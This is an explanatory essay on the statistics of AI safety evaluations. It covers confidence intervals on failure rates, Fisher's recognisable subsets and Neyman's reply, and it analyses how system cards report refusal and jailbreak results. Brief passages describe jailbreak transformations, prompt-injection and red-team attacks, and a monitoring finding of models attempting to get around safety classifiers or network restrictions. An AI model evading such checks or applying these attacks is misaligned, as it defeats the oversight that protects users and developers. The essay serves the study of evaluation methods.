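# When a 95% confidence interval on an AI model's safety failure rate misleads: Fisher's recognisable subsets

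## What does a 95% confidence interval on a failure rate claim?

AI developers and outside evaluators measure a model's safety by sending it many requests that it should refuse or handle carefully, and counting the unsafe responses. The share of unsafe responses is an estimate of the model's failure rate. Some reports add a 95% confidence interval, a range around the estimate (such as 25% to 38%) that the evaluator calculates from the same results to allow for chance in which requests were tested. The 95% is a probability, and the British statistician R. A. Fisher held that a probability of this kind applies to a particular case only if the case belongs to no recognisable subset. A recognisable subset is a group within the wider collection of cases that an observer can identify without knowing the outcomes, and in which the probability is different. To apply Fisher's condition to a safety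 test, we first need to know what the 95% is a probability of.

### How evaluators count failures

A language model is a program that writes text in response to other text, called the prompt. A benchmark is a fixed set of prompts, with rules for scoring the responses, that evaluators can put to different models. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, made up of nine countries and the European Union, calls each question a test item and each attempt at it a trial in its guide for outside testers, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). Many benchmarks measure ability, such as skill at graduate-level science. A safety benchmark consists of requests that the model ought not to fulfil, such as a request for help with a crime, and the model passes an item by responding safely. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced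 draft guidance on automated benchmarks in January 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes these benchmarks as common and especially useful to organisations short of time, expertise or resources.

In a red-team exercise, people or programs play the part of an attacker and search for prompts that make the model misbehave. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure for one kind of attack, the jailbreak. The red team starts from a set of plainly harmful requests and transforms each one, perhaps by adding an instruction to begin the answer with "Sure, here's" or by rewriting the request in a computer encoding. It then calculates the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful goals that the attacks achieved. Red-teaming does not observe ordinary use. Evaluators need field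 testing for that, which GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* distinguishes from red-teaming by its use of realistic scenarios with human users.

A judge decides whether each response counts as a failure. The judge may be a person, a program that searches the response for certain phrases, or a second language model with written grading instructions. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish the judge from the true criterion, which might be an expert's ruling on whether a response breaks a company's policy. Evaluators want to know how often responses fail by the true criterion, but they have only the judge's verdicts. If a judge misses one real failure in ten, the counts come out too low, and the usual confidence interval does not account for this error. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science therefore advises evaluators to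 check automated scoring against human judgements on a representative sample. The discussion below assumes a judge that never errs, because the problem Fisher pointed out arises even then.

### Population, sample and estimate

Consider an invented model and an invented population of prompts. Half of the population consists of plain harmful requests, and the model gives an unsafe response to 2% of them. The other half consists of the same requests disguised as fiction: a character in a story needs the instructions, and the user asks the model to write the scene. The model fails on 60% of these. Its failure rate over the whole population, meaning the probability that it gives an unsafe response to a prompt drawn at random, is

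½ × 2% + ½ × 60% = 31%.

The 31% is an average over two kinds of prompt, and the model's failure rate isn't close to 31% on either. The average depends on the prompt mix as much as on the model.

An evaluator does not know any of these percentages. She draws a random sample of 200 prompts from the population, runs each one once, and counts 62 failures. The sample proportion, 62/200 = 31%, is her estimate of the failure rate. It happens to equal the true value, but she cannot know that from her results. Another sample of 200 could easily have given 55 failures or 70.

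The estimate and the true value need separate names. Fisher (1922) complained that statisticians used the same word, such as "mean", for both the true value and their estimate of it. Reports on AI models make the same mistake when they call a sample proportion "the failure rate". Below, p is the true failure rate over the population, n is the number of prompts in the sample, X is the number of failures, and p̂ = X/n is the estimate.

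### What happens 95% of the time

Clopper and Pearson (1934) begin their paper on proportions, *The use of confidence or fiducial limits*, by remarking that an estimate is of little use without some indication of its reliability. Most evaluators now rely on Jerzy Neyman's 1937 theory to supply that indication. Under this theory, the statistician carries out a random experiment, calculates a lower and an upper limit from the result by a fixed rule, and states that the true value lies between them.

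Before the experiment, the limits are random because they depend on which sample is drawn, while the true value is a constant. The statement in the third step therefore has a definite probability of being correct, and the statistician can look for a rule that makes this probability 95% whatever the true value is. Someone who follows such a rule throughout a career will be right in about 95% of cases, even if the cases are as different as a model's failure rate and the yield of a wheat field.

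A method's coverage is how often its intervals contain the true value over repeated samples. Its nominal level is the coverage it is supposed to have, here 95%. Actual coverage can differ from the nominal level, as it does for some of the formulas below.

Both terms describe the method. Neyman asked whether, once the sample is in and the rule has produced limits of, for example, 1 and 2, the probability that the true value lies between them still equals the nominal level. "The answer is obviously in the negative," he wrote. The true value is an unknown constant that either lies between 1 and 2 or does not, so in Neyman's theory the probability is one or zero. He compared the statistician to the owner of a roulette bank, who knows how often the bank will win over a long series of games. Seeing where the ball stopped in one game does not help the owner guess how the gamblers bet.

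A 95% confidence interval of 25% to 38% comes from a procedure whose intervals contain the true failure rate 95% of the time. This does not mean there is a 95% chance that this model's failure rate is between 25% and 38%. Many readers understandably interpret it that way, because a regulator deciding about one model has only one interval to go on. A guarantee about a long series of other people's tests is useful to her only if her test is typical of that series.

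### The binomial model

Neyman attached a condition to the long-run promise: the data must follow the probability law that the statistician assumed when choosing the rule. For counts of failures the usual choice is the binomial model, under which the probability of exactly x failures in n prompts is

P(X = x) = [n! / (x!(n − x)!)] · pˣ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˣ.

The 95% figure rests on two assumptions. The first is that the evaluator draws the prompts independently, so that, given the overall failure rate, a failure on one prompt doesn't change the chance of failure on the next. If a test author writes twenty requests and then makes ten paraphrases of each, the 200 prompts contain much less information than 200 separate draws, because a model that fails on one paraphrase will probably fail on the others. The second assumption is that the prompts come from the population the claim is about. Two hundred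 random draws from a collection of English homework questions would meet the first assumption, but the evaluator would learn almost nothing from them about harmful requests.

The number of failures follows the binomial model exactly, even though the two halves of the invented population fail at very different rates. Each draw is equally likely to produce a plain prompt, which fails with probability 2%, or a disguised one, which fails with probability 60%. Before the evaluator looks at what she has drawn, each draw therefore has a 31% chance of failure, and the draws are independent. With p = 0.31 and n = 200, the number of failures averages 62, with a standard deviation of about 6.5.

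### Three formulas

Statisticians have devised many intervals for a proportion, and three matter most here. Each contains the values of p that are consistent with the observed count, but the test for consistency differs. The formulas below follow *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001), with z = 1.96 because 95% of a normal distribution lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its centre.

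The Wald interval is the one in most textbooks:

p̂ ± z √( p̂(1 − p̂) / n ).

The square root is the standard error, an estimate of how much p̂ varies from sample to sample. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the agency's February 2026 publication on benchmark statistics, describes a simple method that divides the standard deviation of the scores by √n. If a failure scores one and a pass scores zero, this gives the Wald standard error. For 62 failures in 200, the standard error is 3.27 percentage points, and the interval runs from 24.6% to 37.4%.

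The weakness of the Wald formula is that it measures the distance between p̂ and every candidate value of p with the same standard error, the one calculated from p̂. Wilson (1927), in *Probable Inference, the Law of Succession, and Statistical Inference*, used for each candidate the standard error that would hold if that candidate were the truth. Finding the limits then means solving a quadratic equation, and the solution is

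(X + z²/2) / (n + z²) ± [ z√n / (n + z²) ] · √( p̂(1 − p̂) + z²/(4n) ).

For 62 failures in 200 trials, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 25.0% to 37.7%. The lower limit is 25% because, if that were the true rate, the standard error would be √(0.25 × 0.75 / 200), or 3.06 percentage points, and the observed 31% would lie 1.96 standard errors above that rate.

Clopper and Pearson dispensed with the normal approximation. Their lower limit L is the value of p at which a count as high as the observed x, or higher, has probability 2.5%. Their upper limit U is the value at which a count as low as x, or lower, has that probability:

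P(X ≥ x) = 0.025 when p = L, and P(X ≤ x) = 0.025 when p = U.

For 62 failures in 200, L is 24.7% and U is 37.9%.

At this sample size and failure rate, the choice between a Wilson and a Wald interval hardly matters. A Wilson interval contains the true 31% whenever the evaluator counts between 50 and 74 failures, which happens in about 94% of samples. A Wald interval also contains it at 75 failures, which raises its coverage to about 95%.

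For a model that rarely fails, the coverage of the Wald interval can fall well below 95%. Brown and colleagues calculated its exact coverage for a true failure rate of 0.5%, and found 94.5% with 591 trials but 79.2% with 592. The drop comes from samples with exactly one failure, which make up about 15% of all samples. Their upper limit is just above 0.5% at 591 trials and just below it at 592, so their intervals no longer contain the true rate. Coverage recovers to 94.8% at 953 trials, then falls to 85.2% at 954. A common textbook rule allows the Wald interval when the expected numbers of successes and failures are both at least five or ten, but this does not guarantee 95% coverage. At a true rate of 50% with 40 trials, both numbers are 20, and coverage is still only 91.9%.

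In large samples with at least five expected failures, the Wilson interval's coverage falls no lower than 93.6%, against 87.0% for Wald. When the true rate is very close to zero, Wilson coverage also has narrow dips, the deepest to about 84%. The Clopper–Pearson interval's main advantage is that its coverage never falls below 95%. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) describes it as by far the most widely used of the intervals with that guarantee. However, its actual coverage is often well above 95%, which makes the interval wider, and Brown and colleagues judged it "wastefully conservative" for anyone who does not need the strict guarantee. For a test with some tens of failures, the Wilson interval is a sensible default. A regulator who wants assurance that coverage never falls below 95% has a reason to prefer Clopper–Pearson. Wald is unsuitable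 for a test with no failures, because its interval then shrinks to the single point zero.

### The visible difference between the prompts

The evaluator of the invented model has done everything properly. She drew her prompts at random from the population she wanted to describe, the binomial model holds, and the judge makes no mistakes. Her 95% Wilson interval, 25.0% to 37.7%, comes from a method whose coverage is close to 95%.

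All three formulas use only two facts about her test, the 200 prompts and the 62 failures. Anyone with her records can also see which prompts were plain and which were disguised as fiction, without looking at any responses. The number of disguised prompts varies by chance. A random draw of 200 will usually include between 86 and 114 of them, and a draw with more of them will tend to produce more failures from the same model. What should a reader who can see which prompts were disguised conclude?

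## How are failure rates and their intervals reported today?

The invented evaluator has records of which prompts were disguised as fiction, but readers of a real safety test usually have only the system card, the document in which a developer describes its tests when it releases a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, describes a weakness much like the invented one. Anthropic's policy experts read test transcripts and found that, in several subject areas, failures were concentrated in requests presented as a mock-up, fiction or role-play. The discussion of this finding gives no separate failure rate for these requests, which the headline rate combines with all the others.

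### One rate for sixteen topics and seven languages

That headline rate comes from single requests that are harmful or clearly break Anthropic's usage policy, covering 16 policy areas in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. Anthropic reports the share of harmless responses, which for Opus 5 was 96.34% (± 0.16%), so the estimated failure rate is 3.66%. This is for prompts sent through the API, the interface that other companies' software uses, with no system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message). On claude.ai, Anthropic's chat site, the system prompt contains safety instructions, and the estimated failure rate is 1.46%. Anthropic measured both rates without the additional safeguards it runs in production, such as programs that monitor conversations as they happen.

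A few topics have their own tables. Through the API, Opus 5 had no failures on child safety, and its failure rate was 0.72% on suicide and self-harm and 3.11% on disordered eating. Anthropic names illegal substances as one of the two areas mainly responsible for Opus 5 doing slightly worse than recent models, but doesn't print a rate for that area beside the overall result. The overall table combines all seven languages, so a company planning a service in Hindi can't tell from it whether the model fails more often in Hindi than in English.

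The difference between the API and the chat site can be much larger. In its card for Claude Fable 5.1, a later model, Anthropic reports harmless rates of 94.67% through the API and 99.53% on claude.ai, so the failure rates are 5.33% and 0.47%, a factor of eleven. Most of the gap between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 on the API came from conversations about illegal substances. In one case the model declined to name an injection dose, then explained in detail how to make an injection safer. Anthropic's judge is deliberately strict and flagged many responses for their practical detail even though they discouraged drug use. Someone who considers this advice sound harm reduction would count fewer failures in the same transcripts.

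### What the ± stands for

Anthropic prints a ± figure beside many of these rates without explaining it in the tables. A smaller test in the Opus 5 card, on election integrity, includes enough detail to work out the method. Anthropic wrote twelve scenarios, such as a user seeking code to help clone an elected official's voice. Simulated users pressed the model further with each message. Anthropic ran every scenario ten times, varying the length of the conversation and the user's persona, for 120 conversations in total. On claude.ai, Opus 5 behaved appropriately throughout 91% (± 5%) of them.

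The Wald formula for 91% of 120 independent trials gives

1.96 × √(0.91 × 0.09 / 120) = 5.1 percentage points,

which rounds to the printed 5. Through the API the result was 91% (± 4%). There, Anthropic combines runs in which the model reasons at length before answering ("thinking") with runs in which it does not. With both settings there would be 240 conversations, and the formula gives 3.6 points. The same calculation reproduces all nine intervals in the table, using 240 conversations for models with both settings and 120 for models that always think first.

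The main test fits the same pattern, although its table doesn't state the number of prompts. If we assume about 27,000 responses for each model with one setting and 54,000 for each model with two, the Wald formula matches all nine intervals in the Opus 5 card's table to within 0.01 percentage points. This suggests that Anthropic treats every response as an independent trial, even when the same prompt appears once with thinking and once without. Such pairs contain less information than separate draws, as do paraphrases of one request. The election test has the same problem on a larger scale, because the formula treats ten conversations built on one scenario as separate draws even though they share one harmful aim.

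Another sign of the Wald formula is that the ± disappears when there are no failures. In the child safety tables, Anthropic reports 99.95% (± 0.05%) for Claude Sonnet 5 but 100% with no ± for Opus 5. A score of 100% still leaves uncertainty about the failure rate. Opus 5 also scored 100% on claude.ai on a separate set of 300 harmful election requests, and the Wilson interval for that failure rate is 0% to 1.3%.

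Anthropic's interval for Fable 5.1 through the API, ± 0.73%, is the only one that does not fit the Wald formula. With 27,000 responses the formula would give ± 0.27%, and ± 0.73% would correspond to about 3,600 responses. Anthropic may have run a smaller test or used a different method, but the table does not show which. A smaller test would only make this estimate less precise, whereas a method that allows for related prompts would suggest that the other intervals are too narrow.

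### Rates without intervals

Several important results come with no interval. To test whether Opus 5 would help with malicious programming, Anthropic ran 61 prompts ten times each, including requests for malware and for code to overwhelm websites with traffic. The model refused in 89.00% of runs, compared with 92.37% for Sonnet 5. Under the results table, Anthropic warns that the ranking of models ignores the margin of error, but it does not give the margin. If all 610 runs were independent, the margin for Opus 5 would be about 2.5 points. If the ten runs of each prompt always had the same outcome, there would be only 61 independent results, and the margin would be about 7.9 points.

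Tests of prompt injection raise a similar difficulty. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides an instruction in material the model reads while working for someone else, such as a web page or an email. In Anthropic's test of Opus 5, an automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan made 200 attempts in each of 40 programming scenarios. With the model's thinking on and no extra safeguards, 0.56% of attempts succeeded, and at least one succeeded in 13 of the 40 scenarios. Anthropic deserves credit for reporting both numbers, because the first alone would probably give readers a very different impression of the risk.

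In a companion test, the attacker targeted models that operate a computer through its screen. Against Opus 5 with thinking, it succeeded in 15 of 2,800 attempts (0.54%), spread evenly over 14 scenarios with 200 attempts each. All 15 successes occurred in one scenario, so the success rate was 7.5% there and zero in the other 13. If Anthropic had added a Wilson interval for all 2,800 attempts, it would have run from 0.3% to 0.9%, which excludes both of those rates.

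The same clumping appears in a benchmark of 1,130 prompt injections that Gray Swan built with government institutes and AI developers. A single attempt against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time. Fifteen independent attempts at that rate would produce at least one success about 38% of the time, but the reported figure is 20.0%. The most likely reason is that some scenarios are much easier to attack than others, so repeated attempts tend to succeed on the same scenarios.

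Human red-teamers' results often cannot be turned into a rate. Anthropic reports that one contractor, Trajectory Labs, spent roughly 74 hours on Fable 5.1 and sent over 6,500 requests, looking for help with cyberattacks. The contractor reported 11 possible breaks across four tasks. Review found that one was permitted work on fixing a vulnerability. In the other ten, the testers had split a task into pieces that Anthropic's policy allows individually. Only four of those ten sessions led to a working exploit, each time with help from a second, weaker model. Dividing 11 by 6,500 would be of little use, because the testers chose their requests to find a weakness and adapted them as they learned. A description of the effort and its findings is more informative than a percentage with an interval.

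### Prompts chosen because models failed on them

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September, is unusually direct about the limits of its failure rates. Its main safety test, Production Benchmarks, uses conversations representative of difficult cases from real use, chosen because OpenAI's existing models were not yet handling them well. The card warns that "Error rates are not representative of average production traffic," and gives a similar warning about its tests for users under 18. It splits the results by safety category, so readers can at least see whether a model does worse on some subjects than on others.

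OpenAI reports 95% confidence intervals for its test of known jailbreaks. The test uses a fixed set of prompts on biology, violence and cybersecurity, written by attacker models that were instructed to get past GPT models. The reported rate is the share of attacks in which the model refused to give unsafe help. OpenAI says it expects lower scores for GPT-5.5 Thinking and GPT-5.6 Sol because the attacks were designed to work on earlier models. This gave GPT-6 Astra an advantage in the comparison that a confidence interval cannot correct.

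These prompts also fall into two identifiable halves, one from an attacker that OpenAI used to generate training data and one from a "held-out" attacker that it kept out of training. OpenAI included the held-out half to test whether Astra's resistance extends to attacks unlike those it was trained on. For someone worried about new attacks, the failure rate on that half is more relevant. If the two halves have different failure rates, an interval around their average could mislead that person even if its coverage over the whole set is exactly 95%.

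Some figures in the cards come closer to ordinary use. Anthropic monitors its own staff's work with Opus 5, along with some test transcripts, and found attempts to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the responses it monitored. In OpenAI's simulation on more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, its programming agent, Astra received about half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. These rates mainly reflect use by employees at AI companies doing mostly technical work, so they are probably a poor guide to how the models respond to a teenager in distress or someone seeking drugs.

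### Comparisons between models

Developers mostly use these numbers to compare one model with another. The summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Sonnet 5 describes the model as performing similarly to its predecessors on harmful requests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, reports election results slightly below those of Opus 5 but "within the margin of error". OpenAI says Astra scored worse on hateful requests involving images, but that the difference was not statistically significant.

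A comparison between two models is easier to defend than an absolute failure rate. If both face the same prompts, an unusually hard set will tend to raise both failure rates, and some of the effect cancels in the difference. In Anthropic's automated behavioural audit, one AI model probes another across about 1,600 scenarios, each run twice, and a third scores the behaviour. The charts of average scores show 95% confidence intervals, and Anthropic explains their use more clearly than the other cards do. It cautions that the absolute scores reflect the choice of scenarios and are often hard to interpret, so they are useful mainly for comparing models.

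Even comparisons can mislead if the test changes. In the Opus 5 card, Claude Fable 5 has a harmless rate of 98.51% (± 0.14%) on claude.ai. In the Fable 5.1 card, the same model on the same site has a rate of 99.54% (± 0.07%). Its estimated failure rate fell by more than two thirds, from 1.49% to 0.46%, and the two intervals do not overlap. Anthropic attributes such differences to "routine evaluation updates". The change was about seven times the margin printed in July. A regulator who had treated the first interval as a range for Fable 5's failure rate in general would have been badly misled, although it may have been a good interval for the July version of the test.

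The table below lists the main tests. The second column gives the method used to calculate each interval, and the third gives the population that the prompts could at best be considered a sample of.

| Test | Interval | Population | Breakdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: single harmful requests to Opus 5 | ± figure that matches the Wald formula, with every response independent | Requests like those Anthropic wrote or collected for 16 policy areas and seven languages | API and claude.ai; separate tables for some topics; languages combined |
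| Anthropic: election conversations with Opus 5 | ± figure that matches the Wald formula, with every conversation independent | Simulated conversations built on twelve scenarios | API and claude.ai |
| Anthropic: malicious programming requests to Opus 5 | None | Repeated runs of 61 prompts | Malicious requests; sensitive but permitted requests |
| Anthropic: prompt injection against Opus 5 in programming | None | Attempts by one automated attacker in 40 scenarios | Attempts and scenarios; with and without thinking; with and without extra safeguards |
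| Anthropic: behavioural audit of Opus 5 | 95% interval around an average score | Investigations based on about 1,600 chosen scenarios | Type of behaviour |
| OpenAI: known jailbreaks against GPT-6 Astra | 95% interval, with no formula given beside the results | Attacks that AI models wrote to get past GPT models | Biology, violence and cybersecurity |

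## What did Fisher mean by a recognisable subset?

Suppose the evaluator of the invented model picks one prompt at random from the population and asks how likely the model is to fail on it. Before she reads the prompt, the answer is 31%. If she reads it and finds a character in a story asking for instructions, the answer becomes 60%, because that is the model's failure rate on disguised requests. The failure rate over the whole population hasn't changed, but she now knows which half this prompt came from. Fisher wanted a general rule for when the frequency in a class is also the probability for one of its members.

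### From a class to one of its members

Fisher defined a probability as a frequency in a population, usually an imaginary, infinite one. He also used it to measure how strongly a reasonable person should believe something about a single case. Zabell (1992), in *R. A. Fisher and the Fiducial Argument*, points out that for years Fisher did not explain how to get from the frequency to the belief, a question philosophers call the problem of the single case. In 1935 Fisher wrote that the frequency applies to an individual we regard as a "typical member" of the population, but he did not say what makes a member typical.

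A standard mathematical definition of the probability of throwing an ace is the limit that the share of aces approaches as the throws continue without end. Fisher (1958), in *The Nature of Probability*, objected that a gambler could roll the die until it wore down to a sphere and still be a long way from infinity. More seriously, the gambler learns nothing from this definition about the one throw he has bet on. Aces could make up one-sixth of all throws but a different share of some group that includes his throw.

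### The three requirements

Fisher gave his solution in a 1956 book, *Statistical Methods and Scientific Inference*, and repeated it in the 1958 article. A correct statement of probability has three requirements:

1. There is a reference set, a well-defined collection of cases with a measurable frequency.
2. The case in question belongs to that set.
3. Nobody making the statement can recognise a subset that contains the case and has a different frequency.

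Fisher considered the third requirement the most novel, and illustrated it with the example of a registrar of births. If 51% of recorded births are boys, the registrar can properly tell expectant parents that the probability of a boy is 51%. But if the records show a higher share of boys among first births, and the parents mention that this is their first child, the registrar must look up the figure for first births, which replace all births as the reference set.

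A subset matters only if it is both recognisable and relevant. It is relevant if the frequency in it differs from the frequency in the whole set. The gambler can recognise throws made on a Friday, but aces are no more common on Fridays. Throws that land on an odd number are relevant, since a third of them are aces, but nobody can recognise them before the die lands. Fisher then imagined that the gambler hires a student who can supposedly foresee throws and who nudges him when an ace is coming. If a third of the throws after a nudge are aces, the gambler's probability of an ace after a nudge is one-third. If the student turns out to have no such gift, the probability goes back to one-sixth.

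The same distinctions apply to prompts. Prompts with even serial numbers are recognisable but irrelevant. Prompts that the model will answer unsafely are as relevant as possible, but the evaluator cannot identify them in advance. Disguised prompts are both recognisable and relevant.

A program that guesses whether a prompt is disguised would play the part of the student. Suppose it flags 80% of disguised prompts and 20% of plain ones. Because the two kinds are equally common in the invented population, 80% of the flagged prompts are disguised, and the failure rate among flagged prompts is

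0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 2% = 48.4%.

The failure rate is 13.6% among the prompts it does not flag. Someone who sees only the flag should use 48.4% for a flagged prompt, while someone who reads the prompt should use 60% or 2%, depending on the prompt. Both can be right because they have different information.

This dependence on information separates probability from ordinary mathematical proof. A theorem that follows from three axioms still follows if we add two more, but new information can overturn a statement of probability. Fisher therefore called his third requirement "a postulate of ignorance". The ignorance has to be genuine, because he insisted that anyone reasoning under uncertainty must take all the available data into account. So 31% is still incorrect for an evaluator who has the prompt but chooses not to read it.

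Recognising a subset is easier than knowing its failure rate. The registrar had tables, but readers of a system card often have none. In the subject areas where Claude Opus 5's failures clustered in fiction and role-play, a reader worried about a role-play request has good reason to reject the overall rate of 3.66%, but no precise figure to replace it.

### Subsets of prompts and subsets of results

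In all these examples, the reference set consists of the things we count, such as births, throws or prompts. The 95% attached to a confidence interval is also a frequency, but its reference set consists of possible tests, each with its own 200 prompts, count of failures and interval. A recognisable subset is then a group of tests that share a visible feature and whose intervals contain the true failure rate either more or less often than 95% of the time.

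Samples that include 114 disguised prompts form such a group. They tend to contain too many failures, so their intervals miss the true 31% more than one time in twenty. The interval is therefore flawed even as an estimate of the overall failure rate. Separately, 31% is the wrong rate for a disguised request. If the evaluator always tested exactly 100 prompts of each kind and used a formula designed for that, every sample would have the same prompt mix, so the mix could no longer identify such a group. Even then, the average would be a poor guide to either kind of prompt.

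An interval can also be badly misleading when all the prompts are alike. Casella's *Conditional Inference from Confidence Sets* describes an example by the statistician Debabrata Basu, adapted here to failure rates. An evaluator never tests the model. Instead, she spins a wheel that stops on red 5% of the time, on blue 5% and on white 90%. On red she reports that the failure rate is below 10%, on blue that it is 10% or more, and on white that it is between 0% and 100%. The white report is always correct. Exactly one of the red and blue reports is also correct, whatever the true rate, so her coverage is exactly 95% for every model.

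Anyone who reads her report can tell which colour came up. A report of "between 0% and 100%" is certain to be correct, and a report of "below 10%" is certain to be wrong if the model fails 31% of the time. The example is artificial, but it shows that correct coverage does not by itself justify 95% confidence in a particular interval.

Fisher thought two further conditions would prevent this kind of failure. The statistician must have no prior knowledge of how the unknown quantity is distributed, and the interval must use all the information in the data about that quantity. If it omits some, another feature of the data could pick out a subset with a different probability. For example, an interval calculated only from 62 failures in 200 prompts omits the number of disguised prompts. Fisher was sure that the standard interval for the mean of a normal population, which uses Student's t distribution,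 had no recognisable subsets, but Buehler and Feddersen proved him wrong in 1963.

### Fisher's criticism of Welch

Fisher's best-known use of the idea against another statistician concerned the Behrens–Fisher problem. The task is to compare the means of two normal populations when their variances, which measure how widely the individual values are spread, are unknown and may differ. With n measurements from each population, sample means x̄₁ and x̄₂, and sample variances s₁² and s₂², a natural test statistic is

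t = (x̄₁ − x̄₂) / √( (s₁² + s₂²)/n ).

The statistician concludes that the population means differ if t is further from zero than some critical value. B. L. Welch chose critical values that depend on the two sample variances. When the population means are equal, he wanted the statistician to wrongly find a difference in about 5% of all samples, whatever the true variances. A widely used book of statistical tables included Welch's values, and Fisher attacked them in *On a Test of Significance in Pearson's Biometrika Tables (No. 11)* (1956).

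Fisher considered only the samples in which s₁² and s₂² are equal. If the population means are also equal, then among these samples, as Casella sets out, the probability that t is further from zero than a critical value c is

P( |T| > r·c ),

where T follows Student's t distribution with 2(n − 1) degrees of freedom. The number r depends on the true standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂. Working through the algebra gives r = 2σ₁σ₂/(σ₁² + σ₂²), which equals 1 if the populations have the same variance and is smaller otherwise. A smaller r makes a false finding more likely. Among samples with equal variances, Welch's error rate is therefore never below the nominal level, and it can be well above it.

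For example, if there are seven measurements from each population and one standard deviation is twice the other, r = 0.8. In the version of Welch's test commonly used now, the critical value for samples with equal variances is 2.18. The probability of a false finding among these samples is the probability that T is further from zero than 1.74, which is about 11%. The error rate over all samples stays close to 5% because the rate is lower in other samples.

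The same thing happens to the matching confidence interval, which contains every difference between the means that the test would not reject. In the example, it covers the true difference in about 89% of these samples. A scientist can see from her own data that the two sample variances are equal. She doesn't know the true variances, so she can't calculate the exact coverage, but she knows it is at most 95% and probably lower.

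Casella cautions that Fisher had good intuition for choosing subsets but left no general method for doing so. Poor performance in a group of samples may not count against a statistical procedure if the group is not a sensible basis for inference, and Casella finds it hard to tell why Fisher singled out samples by their variances.

Fisher's own solution to the problem also had a weakness: Maurice Bartlett showed in 1936 that its error rate in repeated samples did not match its nominal level. Fisher later acknowledged that the test rejects true hypotheses less often than the stated 5%. Yates (1939), in *An apparent inconsistency arising from tests of significance based on fiducial distributions*, defended the test by arguing that its critics neglected relevant information. In the same year, Fisher argued that samples a scientist did not draw are irrelevant to what she may infer from those she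 did. Zabell shows that this was a major change of position, because Fisher had justified his first intervals by how often they would be correct in repeated sampling.

### Neyman's reply

In 1955 Fisher accused Neyman of breaking the rules of logic by accepting that the random limits of a confidence interval contain the true mean with probability 95%, but rejecting the same statement once the limits had values such as 92.99 and 93.01. Neyman (1956), in *Note on an Article by Sir Ronald Fisher*, answered with two throws of a fair coin. The number of heads equals 1 with probability one-half. If both throws come up heads and we substitute 2 for the number of heads, we get the nonsensical statement that 2 equals 1 with probability one-half.

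Fisher's third requirement can account for the coin example, because two heads is a recognisable subset of the possible results in which "exactly one head" is never true. The limits 92.99 and 93.01 do not usually reveal whether the mean lies between them, so the coin example is not enough to show that the 95% must stop applying. Neyman's more basic reason, which he gave in 1937, was that the true value is a constant. He wrote in 1961 that he had not replied to Fisher's 1956 book, so his answer to the argument about subsets has to be inferred from his general theory.

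That answer is strong for anyone who must judge many models by one rule. In 1934 Neyman described coverage as the "probability of our being right when applying a certain rule". A regulator might license a model only if the upper limit of its 95% Clopper–Pearson interval is below 5%. A model with a true failure rate of 5% or more would then have at most a 2.5% chance of getting a licence. If developers submitted 1,000 such models, the regulator could expect to license no more than 25 of them.

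This guarantee requires no assumption about how common unsafe models are. The regulator also doesn't have to decide, after seeing the results, which features of a test deserve attention. This protects her from a developer who searches a disappointing test for an unusual feature and then claims that the normal rule should not apply. Some samples will contain too many disguised prompts and others too few, but the 2.5% already allows for both. Fisher conceded in 1934 that statements of this kind are true, but he objected, in a passage Zabell quotes, that readers must understand them "not to be the whole truth".

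Suppose all 1,000 models have a true failure rate of at least 5%. The regulator's rule works as intended and stops about 975 or more of them, but every model that gets a licence is unsafe by her standard, and every licensed model's interval is wrong. Licensed models are a recognisable subset of the models tested, so a customer choosing one cannot treat its licence as 97.5% assurance, even though the regulator has good reason to keep using the rule.

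### The error-statistical defence

The philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo gives a single interval more meaning than Neyman's long-run reading does. In *Neyman's Performance and Fisher's Fiducial Probability*, Mayo (2018) agrees with Neyman that the probability belongs to the method, and calls it a fallacy to substitute the observed limits into the probability statement, as Fisher did. But she asks whether a method's error rate might help assess the particular inference as well as describe future performance. Her approach, error statistics, counts data as good evidence for a claim if the test would probably have given a less favourable result had the claim been false.

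The evaluator's 62 failures in 200 prompts are good evidence that the invented model's failure rate is above 25%. If the rate were exactly 25%, only about 3% of random samples of 200 prompts would produce 62 or more failures, and a lower rate would make such a count even rarer. She has drawn a conclusion about this model rather than about a long series of tests, and she has done so without assigning a probability to the failure rate.

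The argument depends on 3% being the right figure for her sample. In discussing Fisher, Mayo describes the absence of recognisable subsets as the condition under which error probabilities "rubbed off" on a particular case. If the evaluator can see that 114 of her 200 prompts are disguised, that condition fails. A model that failed on 2% of plain prompts and 48% of disguised ones would have an overall failure rate of 25%, but in a sample with 114 disguised prompts out of 200, it would have about an 18% chance of producing 62 failures or more. Her evidence that the rate is above 25% is therefore much weaker than it would be if that chance were 3%.

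## How can an interval with correct coverage be shown to fail on a subset?

Fisher relied on his own judgement to find recognisable subsets. In 1959 the statistician Robert Buehler proposed a betting game as a test that anyone could apply. If a method's intervals deserve 95% confidence, the person who reports them should be willing to bet on them at the matching odds of 19 to 1. An opponent who sees the same data, and knows nothing more about the true value, should not be able to win reliably.

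### Buehler's betting game

Cousins (2011), in *Negatively Biased Relevant Subsets Induced by the Most-Powerful One-Sided Upper Confidence Limits*, calls the players Peter and Paula. Peter tells Paula his rule for calculating intervals, and they then play many rounds:

1. Peter runs an experiment, shows Paula the data and states his interval.
2. Paula bets that the interval contains the true value, bets that it doesn't, or declines to bet.
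3. A referee who knows the true value settles the bet.

For a 95% interval, Paula risks 5 cents to win 95 when she bets against Peter, and 95 cents to win 5 when she bets with him. More generally, if the nominal level is γ, she risks 1 − γ to win γ when she bets against him. Suppose Peter's interval is correct in a share q of the rounds in which she does so. Her average profit per bet is

(1 − q)γ − q(1 − γ) = γ − q.

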